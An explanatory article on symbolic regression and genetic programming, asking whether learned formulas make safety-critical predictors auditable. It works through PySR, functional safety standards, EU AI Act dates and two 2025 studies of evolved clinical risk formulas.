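# Do symbolic and program-based predictors make safety-critical AI auditable?

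## What are symbolic and program-based predictors, and how are they learned?

A symbolic predictor is a machine-learning model whose complete prediction rule is an explicit formula, a set of rules or a short program. The usual way to get one is symbolic regression, which searches for both the form and the constants of a mathematical expression that fits the data. Ordinary regression starts with a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants. Many symbolic regression tools use genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas or programs, varies them by mutation and recombination, and selects the better ones.

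*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) traces symbolic regression to 1970s programs such as BACON, which looked for patterns in data, and to John Koza's 1992 work, which gave genetic programming its present form. Scientists have been the main users because they want an equation they can think about as well as a prediction.

Safety is a different reason for interest in these predictors. When a prediction affects a patient's treatment or the shutdown of a turbine, someone other than the developer may need to audit the predictor, which means examining whether it meets stated safety requirements. A one-line formula looks much easier to audit than a neural network. But arguing that a reader could find a dangerous fault in such a formula does not show that a reader has found one.

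### One prediction, two models

PySR is a widely used open-source program for symbolic regression. Its introductory page, *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, demonstrates it on 100 data points with five input variables, x₀ to x₄. The quantity to predict is x₀² + 2.5382·cos(x₃) − 0.5. Given only the data, PySR runs a short search and returns a formula that, when multiplied out, is the same expression to several decimal places.

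A neural network could learn the same task, and with enough data it might predict about as well as the formula on inputs like those it trained on. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A modest network for this problem, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, has 4,609 adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell from a printout of those numbers that three of the five inputs are irrelevant. In the formula this is obvious, because x₁, x₂ and x₄ do not appear. The formula also shows that x₃ can never move the prediction by more than about 2.54 either way from its midpoint, while x₀ can move it without limit.

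The demonstration is an easy case because a short formula generated the data, the data contained no noise, and the permitted operators included cosine. Data from a hospital or a power plant may not follow any short formula.

### How genetic programming finds a formula

Genetic programming stores each formula as an expression tree. Operators such as + and cos are at the inner nodes, and variables and constants are at the leaves. To make a prediction, the computer works from the leaves up to the root, applying each operator to the values of the nodes directly below it.

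To start the search, the user lists the permitted operators, and the software randomly combines them with variables and constants into a first population of formulas. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, Cranmer (2023) starts from expressions of three nodes, such as 3.2 + x₁. By default, according to PySR's *API Reference*, 31 populations of 27 formulas each evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange members.

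Every candidate then gets a fitness, typically its mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values. This measure treats an error on a healthy patient the same as an equal error on a dying one. A developer who wants some errors to count more has to change the measure, and PySR accepts a custom error function and a separate weight for each data point.

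Selection decides which formulas become parents. The most common method is the tournament. By default, PySR draws 15 formulas at random and takes the fittest with a probability of 0.982; otherwise it moves on to the next best. Because a tournament compares average performance, it can discard a formula that is mediocre overall but unusually good on a few hard cases. Aldeia studies an alternative, ε-lexicase selection, which gives such formulas a better chance of surviving. It takes the data points one at a time in random order and at each point discards the candidates whose error exceeds the lowest error by more than a tolerance ε.

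Crossover builds new formulas by exchanging branches between two parents. Suppose that the parents are x₀·x₀ + 3 and 2·cos(x₃), and that the search happens to pick the leaf 3 in the first and the branch cos(x₃) in the second:

```
Parent A            Parent B            Child 1

    +                  ×                   +
   / \                / \                 / \
  ×   3              2   cos             ×   cos
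 / \                      |             / \    |
x0  x0                    x3          x0  x0   x3
```

The first child is x₀·x₀ + cos(x₃), which has the right general shape for the demonstration problem. The second child, 2 × 3, is useless, and selection will soon remove it. Random branch swaps like this one often produce offspring worse than both parents, and researchers have long argued over whether crossover helps the search. By default, PySR uses crossover for under 3% of its variation steps.

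Mutation changes a single formula. For example, the search might insert a multiplication by a random constant above the cosine in the first child, producing x₀·x₀ + 1.7·cos(x₃). Other mutations replace one operator with another, cut off a branch, or discard the formula and start over. The new formula then replaces an existing one in the population, which in PySR is the oldest rather than the least accurate. Cranmer adopted this rule to keep the population from settling too early on one kind of formula.

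The value 1.7 was a guess. Early genetic programming relied almost entirely on guessing to find constants, which works poorly. Modern programs use a standard numerical optimiser, which adjusts the constants to reduce error without changing the shape of the tree. In the demonstration, the optimiser set the multiplier in this eight-node formula to 2.4566. The true value is 2.5382, but the formula has no term for the −0.5, and the cosine term partly compensates for its absence. Adding two nodes to include the missing constant produced the correct multiplier.

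PySR also simplifies its formulas algebraically, but only occasionally, because simplifying too often can remove useful intermediate expressions. For example, a simplifier would reduce x·x − x·x to zero, but a single mutation could turn it into x·x − x·y, which may be the expression that fits the data.

The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at a time limit, or once a formula reaches a target the user chose in advance. The search may not have found the best formula by then. Symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best expression in reasonable time for every problem. A second run on the same data may also produce a different formula. To make a PySR search repeatable, the user has to fix the random seed and switch off parallel processing, and neither is the default. An auditor who wants to reproduce a formula from its data would need to know whether the developer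 did both.

### Why formulas grow, and how to measure their size

Unless the search limits or penalises length, the formulas in a population keep getting longer. One reason is that each extra constant gives the optimiser another value to adjust, which improves the fit, though part of the improvement is only a closer match to noise. Another is that x², for example, can be written in only a few short ways but in infinitely many long ones, such as x·x + x − x. Because the long versions predict equally well, random variation drifts towards them. Growth without a matching gain in accuracy is called bloat.

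Bloat makes a formula tiresome to read and can also make it fail on new cases. Aldeia cites 2017 experiments by Helmuth and colleagues in which evolved programs that failed on new cases often handled them correctly after simplification. The failures were probably caused by surplus code that had no effect on the training cases but changed the output on new ones. Some researchers, however, think redundancy helps the search move between good formulas separated by many poor ones, and that constant simplification during a run is therefore harmful.

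Limiting the growth of formulas requires a measure of their complexity. By default, PySR counts nodes, so every operator, variable and constant adds one. For example, x₀·x₀ has complexity 3, and the finished formula in the demonstration has complexity 10. Another measure, which Aldeia takes from work by La Cava and colleagues in 2019, multiplies an operator's weight by the sum of the complexities of the nodes directly below it. If a variable has weight 1 and a cosine has weight 3, then cos(x) has complexity 3 and cos(cos(x)) has complexity 9, while node counting gives 2 and 3. This penalizes nesting, which people find hard to follow.

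Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a formula's complexity, and every measure is a proxy for whether a particular reader can understand the formula. Cranmer gives the example of the dilogarithm, a special function that a particle physicist may see every week but a specialist in fluids almost never sees. PySR therefore lets the user set how much each operator adds to a formula's complexity score.

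The simplest way to limit the growth of formulas is to cap their size, which PySR does at 30 nodes by default. Another is to add a penalty for size to the error. PySR also has a less common method of its own, which penalizes a formula more heavily the more formulas of the same size the population has recently contained. This keeps both short and long candidates in the population, so the search can still improve a simple formula late in the run.

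### Picking one formula from the list

A run ends with a list of formulas. Ideally this is the Pareto front, the set of candidates of which none can become more accurate without also becoming more complex. Somebody, or some rule, must then choose. PySR computes a score for each formula in the list: the fall in the natural logarithm of the error (the "loss") since the previous entry, divided by the complexity added. The first three of the six entries in the demonstration look like this:

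| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.432 | 1 | 42.354 | 0 |
| x₀·x₀ | 3 | 3.437 | 1.256 |
| x₀·x₀ − 0.281 | 5 | 3.358 | 0.012 |

The second score is (ln 42.354 − ln 3.437) / (3 − 1) = 2.511 / 2, or 1.256. Replacing the constant with x₀² adds two nodes and removes more than 90% of the error. The third formula adds another two nodes but removes hardly any more error, so its score is close to zero.

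By default, PySR selects the highest-scoring formula among those whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest in the list. If the list had ended after these three, the limit would have been 5.04, which would have excluded the constant, and PySR would have selected x₀². That model ignores x₃, although x₃ can change the true value by about 5 across its range. The actual list was longer, and PySR selected the last formula, which had a printed loss of zero, far below the others.

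Other settings select a formula by accuracy alone or by score alone, so the same run can return different formulas. An auditor who receives only one therefore has good reason to ask for the whole list.

### Other ways to the same kind of model

Grammatical evolution, which Conor Ryan, JJ Collins and Michael O'Neill introduced in 1998, is a form of genetic programming in which a grammar determines which expressions can be produced. The search works on lists of whole numbers. Each number selects one of the grammar's rules, and applying the rules in sequence produces an expression. If the grammar contains no division, no candidate can divide by zero, and if it allows temperature only inside one particular term, temperature can't appear anywhere else in a candidate. However, the search is rougher, because changing one number early in the list can change everything that follows in the expression.

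Many real systems behave differently on either side of a threshold, and a single smooth formula describes them badly. Cranmer handles this with a conditional operator, which lets PySR find, for example, a power law whose exponent changes at x = 5. A model with several such conditions is already a short program. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), a reference work on machine learning for physicists, uses the term "programmatic models" for methods that recover code-like rules from data. A programmatic policy is a program that controls something, such as a valve or a vehicle, and that was found by searching a deliberately restricted language.

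The newest methods use large language models to propose expressions. *EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the skeleton of an equation as Python code, leaving blanks for the constants, and a separate optimiser fills them in. The system then selects equations by weighing error against the number of nodes, as the older programs do. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and about 1,000 candidate expressions per problem, it had the lowest error in seven of eight comparisons on a benchmark of 129 scientific problems. None of the methods compared recovered the true equations satisfactorily, so a formula can predict well and still have the wrong structure. The language model also adds a few sentences to each equation about what its terms mean, but fitting the constants does not test whether those sentences are right.

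In distillation, the developer trains a neural network, records its outputs for many inputs, and fits a simpler model to those outputs. PySR calls this "symbolic distillation" when the simpler model is a formula. Distillation is useful because symbolic regression works best with a few variables, whereas networks can find simple patterns in data with many. Fidelity is how closely the simpler model reproduces the network. It is separate from accuracy, since a formula may reproduce the network's mistakes perfectly.

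### The case that advocates make

The argument for trusting such models rests on the difference between a model that people can understand and a model that comes with an explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in 2019, when she urged developers to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models from the start. Her central point is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it, because a completely faithful explanation would compute the same thing and make the black box unnecessary. Every explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. Rudin also disputed the common belief that understandable models must be less accurate. Her examples were mostly rule lists and simple scoring systems, and others have applied the argument to symbolic regression.

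The review *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) defines a model as interpretable if a person can trace the relation between input and output logically or mathematically "in a succinct manner", and counts models in the form of equations as meeting that test. It also suggests that in fields such as healthcare, regulators may never admit models that fail the test, however accurate they are. Aldeia stresses that people can take apart and study the same expression that makes the predictions. He points to a scoring equation for treatment-resistant hypertension, which La Cava and colleagues obtained in 2023 from electronic health records. A doctor who questions one of its predictions can redo the calculation by hand. Grosso and colleagues also claim that closed formulas, because they are compact, often extrapolate successfully, meaning that they predict well for inputs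 outside the range of the training data.

Distilled formulas fit this argument only if the developer replaces the network with the formula. The formula is then the model, and whatever an auditor finds in it is true of the system in use. If the network still makes the predictions, the formula is an explanation of a black box, and Rudin's objection applies in full.

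## What must an audit of a safety-critical predictor establish?

An auditor who receives a formula needs something to compare it with. Reading the formula shows what it computes, but the auditor has to decide whether it is fit to shut down a turbine or rank patients for treatment. That decision takes five checks, whether the predictor is a formula or a neural network:

1. Someone has stated what the predictor must and must not do.
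2. A competent reader can follow the rule from the inputs to the output.
3. The safety properties, which are precise statements such as "predicted risk never falls as load rises", hold for every input in the permitted range.
4. Someone has measured how the predictor behaves on rare events and on inputs outside the training range.
5. When the predictor fails, engineers can trace the failure to a part of the model, correct that part and test the model again.

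Advocates of symbolic predictors mostly cite their readability. A short formula may also be easier to prove properties of and to repair, but nobody can work out from the formula alone what requirements the predictor must meet.

### Why a readable formula is not a specification

Take an invented example. A search returns this formula for the risk r that a turbine bearing will fail within a month:

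r = 0.004·(T − 60) + 0.0002·(L − 50)²

Here T is the bearing temperature in degrees Celsius and L is the load as a percentage of the turbine's rated maximum. Any engineer can follow the formula. At 80 °C, the predicted risk is 0.26 at 20% load, 0.08 at 50% load and 0.40 at 90% load. Raising the load from 20% to 50% therefore cuts the predicted risk by more than two thirds.

Whether that is a fault depends on the turbine. If more load always strains this bearing, the formula is wrong for every load below 50%, and an operator who trusted it might add load to protect a hot bearing. But some water turbines vibrate badly at part load, and the formula may be right for one of those. The formula is the same in both cases, so engineers who know the machine have to judge whether it is right. They also have to decide at what risk the turbine should stop, and how many needless shutdowns to accept to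 avoid one missed failure.

Engineers in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, normally settle such matters before they build anything. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged reissue of ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes how developers of conventional safety software start from a hazard analysis, assign one or more countermeasures to each risk, and test each countermeasure separately. In machine learning, including symbolic regression, the training data and the error measure take the place of a written specification. An auditor could study the data, the permitted operators and the error measure behind the turbine formula without learning whether risk is allowed to fall as load rises.

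*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) describes a similar distinction in research on public-sector AI. That research, based on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation, separates explaining how a system works from explaining why its decision is appropriate by legal and ethical standards. A formula fully explains how a prediction came about, but an auditor needs a standard from outside the formula to judge whether the prediction is appropriate.

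### What the other checks require

Whether a reader can follow a rule depends on the reader, so an audit should specify the reader and set them a task. For example, a turbine engineer might have to calculate the prediction for a new case by hand, or say which way it will move when the load rises. Experiments are needed to determine whether people who can follow a model also notice its mistakes. The type of model doesn't establish that a reader can follow it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, decision trees soon become too complex to understand in real applications, although people have traditionally regarded them as reasonably explainable. Formulas can also become too complex to follow.

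A safety property must hold for every permitted input, not only the ones that somebody tested. In the turbine formula, the slope of the risk with respect to load is 0.0004·(L − 50), which is negative below 50% load and positive above it. The property "predicted risk never falls as load rises" therefore fails if the permitted range is 0 to 100%, but holds if the range is 50 to 100%. Any claim that the formula is safe needs to specify the range, and the plant needs a way to reject or flag inputs outside it. Software can prove such properties for longer formulas. Similar tools exist for neural networks, but Guo and colleagues note that the difficulty grows exponentially with a network's depth and width.

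A proof of this kind concerns the formula and not the turbine. A predictor could satisfy every stated property and still miss most bearing failures, which is why someone also has to measure its behaviour. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a single figure can hide safety problems, and a model that learns mostly from common cases may overlook extreme but critical ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore ties test data to the hazard analysis through four questions:

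- Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario in the analysis?
- For each risk, do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
- Are there enough test cases for each situation, and are they diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable under small variations that a person would regard as the same case?

The number of test cases matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose the test records contain 20 bearing failures and the predictor catches them all. A predictor that misses 14% of failures would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20, assuming the cases are independent. An auditor therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the predictor misses about one failure in seven.

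Unfamiliar inputs can also arrive after the audit. A technician may replace a sensor with one that has a different bias voltage, or the training data may have left out a season. Sometimes the inputs look normal but the correct output for them has changed. ISO and IEC give the example of a model that determines how close a worker can safely come to a machine. If someone speeds up the machine and the model doesn't account for speed, the old distance is no longer safe, even though the distance sensor reports the same values.

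When a predictor fails, the auditor needs to know whether engineers could find and remove the cause. In functional safety, a systematic failure is one that follows deterministically from a particular cause, such as a design error, and will recur until someone changes the design or the process behind it. A wrong term in a formula causes systematic failures. If the plant recorded the inputs, an engineer can repeat the calculation and check each term to see which one produced the bad prediction. The usual remedy for a neural network is to retrain it with additional data, which may disturb what it had learned about other risks.

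Editing a formula also has side effects, because the search fits its constants together. In the PySR demonstration, the multiplier of the cosine was slightly off while the formula lacked its constant term. An engineer who added the missing constant by hand, without refitting the multiplier, would have fixed one error and left the other. After any correction, someone has to repeat the tests and proofs for the whole formula.

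### Do existing safety standards apply to a learned formula?

When ISO and IEC wrote TR 5469, the established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text offers an example of a scheme that grades AI techniques by how far those standards can nevertheless apply:

| Class | Can developers use the existing standards? |
|---|---|
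| I | Yes. They can develop and review the technique under those standards. |
| II | Partly. Additional methods, such as further verification, have to fill the gaps. |
| III | No. At the time of publication, nobody knew of methods that would reduce the risk enough. |

The scheme's levels also depend on how a system uses the technique. The most demanding level covers AI that is part of a safety system and can make decisions automatically, and the least demanding covers AI kept fully separate from the safety function. For any use that could affect the safety function, the example table allows learning only during development, so a formula that kept evolving while protecting a turbine would not qualify.

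ISO and IEC place a model in Class I when engineers set its parameters by hand, which is often feasible for linear functions and simple logical rules. The existing standards may also apply to a learned model if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training, or extract knowledge from them and validate it. The parameters of neural networks are often too complex for this. The learned turbine formula has four constants, so it might qualify for Class I.

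However, a short formula does not pass an audit automatically. ISO and IEC describe extracting human-understandable knowledge from a trained model as generally the harder way to verify it, and say only that a completely explainable model could "theoretically" count as Class I. Someone still has to analyze the formula, which in the turbine example would include checking whether the dip in risk at half load is real.

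TR 5469 offers guidance, while its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to contain requirements. Part 1 sets requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which will give examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

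### What European law will require, and when

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency, human oversight and robustness, but they do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The lawmakers' stated reasons for amending the Act included delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for assessment.

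A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Whether a model counts as a safety component depends on the purpose its provider gives it, not on its form. Under the amended Act, an AI system has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended solely for convenience or better performance does not have one. The turbine formula could count as a safety component if it triggers an emergency shutdown, but not if the operator uses it only to run the plant more efficiently.

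The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation. These must reflect the requirements in the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components.

The European Union has a list of codes that determines which kinds of AI an outside assessment body may examine. One code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and systems based on "search and optimisation". Another covers machine learning that processes structured data. An evolved formula seems to fit both descriptions, since a search produced it from a table of data. The choice of code could matter, because a body that knows hand-written expert systems well may have less experience judging whether a data set contains enough rare failures.

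### Do governance standards check the decisions themselves?

Guo and colleagues argue that current governance standards mostly check procedures. Their main examples are the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. In their view, an assessor who follows these standards can confirm that a company has a process for managing risk without finding out whether its model makes correct decisions. They call it "audit washing" when a superficial review replaces a technical one.

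Guo and colleagues propose neuro-symbolic AI as a remedy, combining neural networks with explicit rules or logic. They ask for three capabilities: proving that a system obeys a rule, tracing the reasoning behind a decision, and correcting an error without retraining the whole model. These overlap with the checks on safety properties, readability and repair. Their framework does not include written requirements or measured performance on rare events as separate parts, although both affect how useful a proof is.

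Their criticism of the standards is plausible, but they give little support for it. They do not examine the provisions of either standard, and the report they cite for the NIST framework appears to be a different document. TR 5469 partly supports their criticism, since much of its verification advice concerns indirect evidence from how developers built a system. But ISO and IEC also ask for test data on each identified hazard, which is evidence about what the model does. The criticism therefore applies better to general management standards than to functional safety standards.

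The survey also does not test whether neuro-symbolic systems are easier to audit. It reviews 150 papers, each of which had to propose or evaluate a neuro-symbolic design for at least one of the three capabilities. This selection rule prevents a fair comparison with other kinds of model and excludes formulas with no neural part. Guo and colleagues did not audit any systems themselves. They used their own judgement, rather than measurements, to rate five families of systems as low, medium or high on each capability, and they give a short reason for each rating.

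Guo and colleagues give their highest rating for verification to systems in which a symbolic solver produces the final answer, such as AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems. They describe such output as "mathematically correct by definition". In geometry, a solver can check each step against agreed axioms. A hospital or power plant has nothing comparable until someone writes the requirements, and if a requirement is wrong, an auditor can approve a dangerous predictor on the basis of a valid proof. Guo and colleagues leave open whether other fields can state their auditing requirements formally enough to use these methods.

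One study in their review did involve deliberate errors. Prenosil and colleagues (2025) combined the language model GPT-4 with Plato-3, a rule-based expert system, to extract information from reports on medical scans. The combination had a perfect F1 score of 1.00 for deciding which cases to include in a study, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone. (F1 counts both missed cases and false inclusions.) It also intercepted deliberately incorrect anonymisations. This is good evidence that explicit rules can catch a neural model's errors, but checking another model's output is a different task from finding a fault in a learned formula.

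## What unsafe behaviour can be found by reading a formula?

Suppose that a search returns the alarm below, which should warn people with diabetes before their blood glucose falls too low. The alarm is an invented example, although researchers have evolved real predictors of low glucose and measured their performance. A sensor takes a reading every five minutes in mg/dL. The latest reading is g and the one before it is p. The alarm sounds if either condition is true:

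```
g < 90
g + 6 × (g − p) < 70
```

The second condition projects glucose 30 minutes ahead at the rate of change over the last five minutes, and compares the result with 70, a common limit for low glucose. If g is 95 and p is 105, the forecast is 95 + 6 × (−10) = 35, so the alarm sounds even though 95 is a safe reading in itself.

Now suppose the sensor lost contact five minutes ago and the software stored the missing reading as 0. The forecast becomes 95 + 6 × 95 = 665, and the alarm stays silent even if the patient's glucose is falling fast.

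The fault is visible in the minus sign in front of p and the lack of any condition that p must be a real reading. Multiplied out, the forecast is 7g − 6p, so a lower previous reading always makes the patient look safer. When a missing p is stored as 0, the forecast is 7g, which is below 70 only if g is below 10. The first condition would set off the alarm long before g fell that low, so a missing p in effect switches the forecast off. A missing g stored as 0 does not cause this problem, because it meets the first condition and sets off the alarm.

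However, the formula does not show that the software stores missing readings as 0. The auditor has to learn that from the code that prepares the inputs, so an audit has to cover that code too.

The simplest repair is a third condition that sounds a warning whenever p is missing. Another is to use the last valid reading and allow for the t minutes since then, which changes the forecast to g + 30 × (g − p) / t. This fails if the sensor sends the same reading twice with the same time stamp, because g − p and t are then both 0. In many programming languages, 0 divided by 0 gives a value called "not a number", and testing whether that value is below 70 returns false. The alarm stays silent again, so the repaired formula also needs a check on t.

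### What to look for

A reader who knows the application can look for these faults:

- a wrong sign, so that predicted risk falls when a dangerous input rises
- an implausible threshold, such as a fever warning that starts at 45 °C
- a missing variable, such as a formula for bearing failure with no temperature in it
- a variable that stands in for something else, such as a ward number that mostly reflects how ill the staff already thought the patient was
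- a division whose denominator can reach zero.

Two research projects from 2025 printed learned clinical formulas in enough detail to show what a reader could find in them, and the researchers found something in a few places.

### Thresholds in clinical units

Doctors often act at a cut-off. For example, lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and intensive care staff take a level above 2 mmol/L seriously. Ordinary arithmetic can only imitate a cut-off through a long combination of terms, which leaves no single number for a doctor to check. Deng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Logistic‑Gated Operators Enable Auditable Unit‑Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression*, therefore gave genetic programming an extra building block, the logistic gate:

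gate(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

The gate is close to 0 when x is well below the threshold b, 0.5 at b, and close to 1 when x is well above it. The constant a sets how sharply the gate switches. With a = 4, it rises from 0.02 one unit below the threshold to 0.98 one unit above. The search places the gates and adjusts a and b as it runs.

During the search, every input is on a standardised scale, where 0 is its mean in the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above that mean. The software then converts each threshold b back to ordinary units by multiplying it by the standard deviation and adding the mean. If lactate had a mean of 2.5 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 2 mmol/L, a learned threshold of 0.4 would become 3.3 mmol/L, which a doctor can compare with a guideline.

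Deng and colleagues ran the search with ten random seeds on each of three health data sets: MIMIC-IV, which holds intensive care records from a Boston hospital; eICU, which holds similar records from many hospitals; and NHANES, a US national health survey. They took the median threshold for each measurement and calculated how far it was from a clinical reference value. Of the 13 thresholds that they could compare, four were within 10% of the reference and seven within 20%. These are some of them:

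| Data set | Measurement | Learned threshold | Reference | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | 99.0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 69.9 | 65 | 7.6% |
| eICU | Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.32 | 1.5 | 11.7% |
| eICU | Oxygen saturation (%) | 76.0 | 92 | 17.4% |
| eICU | Heart rate (beats per minute) | 79.9 | 100 | 20.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.71 | 1.2 | 42.1% |
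| NHANES | Triglycerides | 29.9 | 150 | 80.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | Lactate (mmol/L) | 4.72 | 2.0 | 135.9% |

Comparing the learned formula with a guideline exposed a bad threshold for triglycerides, which are fats in the blood. Almost everyone has more than 30 mg/dL of them, so the learned threshold, used alone, would flag 99% of the high-risk people in the survey but also 95% of the others. Deng and colleagues call it a degenerate gate that a reviewer should reject. However, the developers found this fault themselves, and nobody was using the formula on patients. The units are also in doubt, because the paper labels the threshold "log-scaled" in one place and gives it in mg/dL in another. An outside auditor would have to settle the units first, since a conversion error could account for the whole gap between the threshold and the guideline.

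A percentage deviation is also a poor guide to danger. The oxygen threshold of 76% is in the paper's middle band, for deviations of 10% to 20%. But healthy people usually have a saturation of at least 95%, and a patient at 80% would be in serious trouble without triggering the gate. The heart rate threshold falls just outside that band, although an early warning at 80 beats per minute is likely to cause many needless alarms at worst.

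The result also depends on the choice of reference value. For creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, the reference is 1.2 for MIMIC-IV and 1.5 for the other intensive care data set. The MIMIC-IV threshold would be off by 14% instead of 42% if it were measured against 1.5.

The thresholds changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the median lactate threshold for MIMIC-IV was 1.89 mmol/L, close to the reference, and all seven thresholds in the comparison were within 20% of their references. A later version, with revised experiments, reports a median of 4.72 mmol/L and interprets it as an alarm for extreme risk. That may be right, but the earlier version also called the old value clinically plausible, and an auditor should be wary of explanations made after the result is known.

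### The short formula and the raw one

Deng and colleagues present their top-ranked formula for MIMIC-IV like this, where vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure and the β's are constants:

risk = β₀ + β₁ × vasopressor use + β₂ × gate(lactate ≥ 4.7)

An intensive care doctor could discuss this formula without any training in machine learning. But the paper's supplement also prints the raw expression that the search returned, and no algebra could turn it into the short formula. The short formula has a lactate gate with a steepness of 3.83. In the raw expression, the gate with that steepness takes its input from another gate, whose own input is 1 divided by vasopressor use. Lactate appears only outside the gates, under square roots and as a multiplier. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for how conscious a patient is, appears twice in the raw expression and not at all in the short formula.

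The paper's software is supposed to check that simplified formulas give the same outputs as the raw ones, so perhaps the supplement prints the wrong expression. Whatever the cause, a doctor who approved the short formula would not have approved the raw one. An auditor needs to read the expression the computer will run, or at least compare the outputs of both versions on the same patients. That means more reading here, because the top formulas for the three health data sets have 40 to 50 nodes.

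### How accurate were the gated formulas?

The formulas with gates were less accurate than those from the best ordinary symbolic regression programs. They accounted for 82% of the variation in the target score on MIMIC-IV, compared with 95% for the best program, 72% compared with 90% on eICU, and 71% compared with 85% on NHANES. Part of the gap comes from the search program, which reached 77%, 74% and 65% on the same data sets without gates. Adding gates therefore improved accuracy on MIMIC-IV and NHANES but not on eICU.

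Deng and colleagues also used the AUROC to test how well the formulas separate high-risk patients from the rest. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-risk patient above a randomly chosen low-risk one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results are hard to interpret because the gated formulas scored differently in two comparisons. In the comparison with AutoScore, a program that builds point-based clinical scores, they reached 0.927 on MIMIC-IV and 0.88 on eICU. In the comparison with the Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each input, they reached only 0.843 and 0.515. The paper describes the data splits and search budget as the same in both comparisons and does not explain the difference. The Explainable Boosting Machine scored at least 0.996 on all three data sets.

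Those scores were nearly perfect because the target was a composite risk score that the researchers had calculated from the same measurements they gave the models, not death or any other outcome. The tests therefore show how well a formula can recover the researchers' score, and a threshold close to a guideline may tell us more about how they constructed that score than about patients.

### Evolved copies of two triage scores

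However, a known answer is useful for testing what a reader can find. In *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025) trained formulas to imitate two scores that hospitals already use to spot patients who may suddenly deteriorate: CART (Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage) and a simplified MEWS (Modified Early Warning Score). Anyone can compare the learned formulas with the published scoring tables.

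The Brush program can place an if–else split anywhere in a formula. It chooses each threshold to minimise the variation in the target on either side of the split. The data covered 10,000 emergency patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. There were 77 input variables, but each score uses at most five. The scores classified about one patient in ten as high risk.

Aldeia and colleagues measured success by the AUPRC, which is high when a model flags most high-risk patients and few others. Guessing would score about 0.1 here and a perfect model 1. Brush averaged 0.99 for CART and 0.95 for MEWS. Without splits, it averaged 0.78 and 0.88, so the splits improved the predictions as well as making them easier to follow.

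The researchers then picked one formula for each score from preliminary runs with slightly different settings, to read closely. Some candidates had a high AUPRC but were no better than guessing when their outputs were turned into yes-or-no answers. The researchers discarded those and took the smallest of the good ones.

The CART formula has 62 nodes. It rates a patient as high risk at once if they take 21 or more breaths a minute, and otherwise works through blood pressure, heart rate and age. If none of its conditions applies, it falls back on this term:

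−189.94 / oxygen saturation

Aldeia and colleagues read an evolved formula and found a variable that did not belong. The formula includes oxygen saturation, which CART does not use, and they suggest that the term is an artifact that could be simplified.

The term has two more faults, which they do not discuss. It is undefined if the software stores a missing saturation as 0, and its sign is wrong. If the term passes straight into the logistic function that produces the final probability, as the printed listing suggests, a patient with a saturation of 100% gets a risk of 13%, while one who is short of oxygen, at 80%, gets only 8.5%. Neither figure is high enough to change a yes-or-no answer, so a test that counts correct answers would not reveal the fault. The fault would matter if a nurse used the percentages to decide whom to see first.

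The MEWS formula has 68 nodes and uses the right vital signs from the 77 inputs. It rates a patient as high risk if their heart rate is at least 111, their systolic blood pressure at least 200 or their temperature at least 38.5 °C. Otherwise, the predicted risk rises with heart rate, breathing rate and the number of recent hospital stays, and falls as blood pressure rises.

The MEWS scoring table also gives points for a slow pulse, a low temperature and slow breathing, all of which the formula leaves out. A patient with a pulse of 38, a temperature of 34.5 °C, a systolic pressure of 110 and 14 breaths a minute gets two MEWS points for the pulse and two for the temperature. Three points are enough for a high-risk rating, but the formula puts this patient's risk at practically zero.

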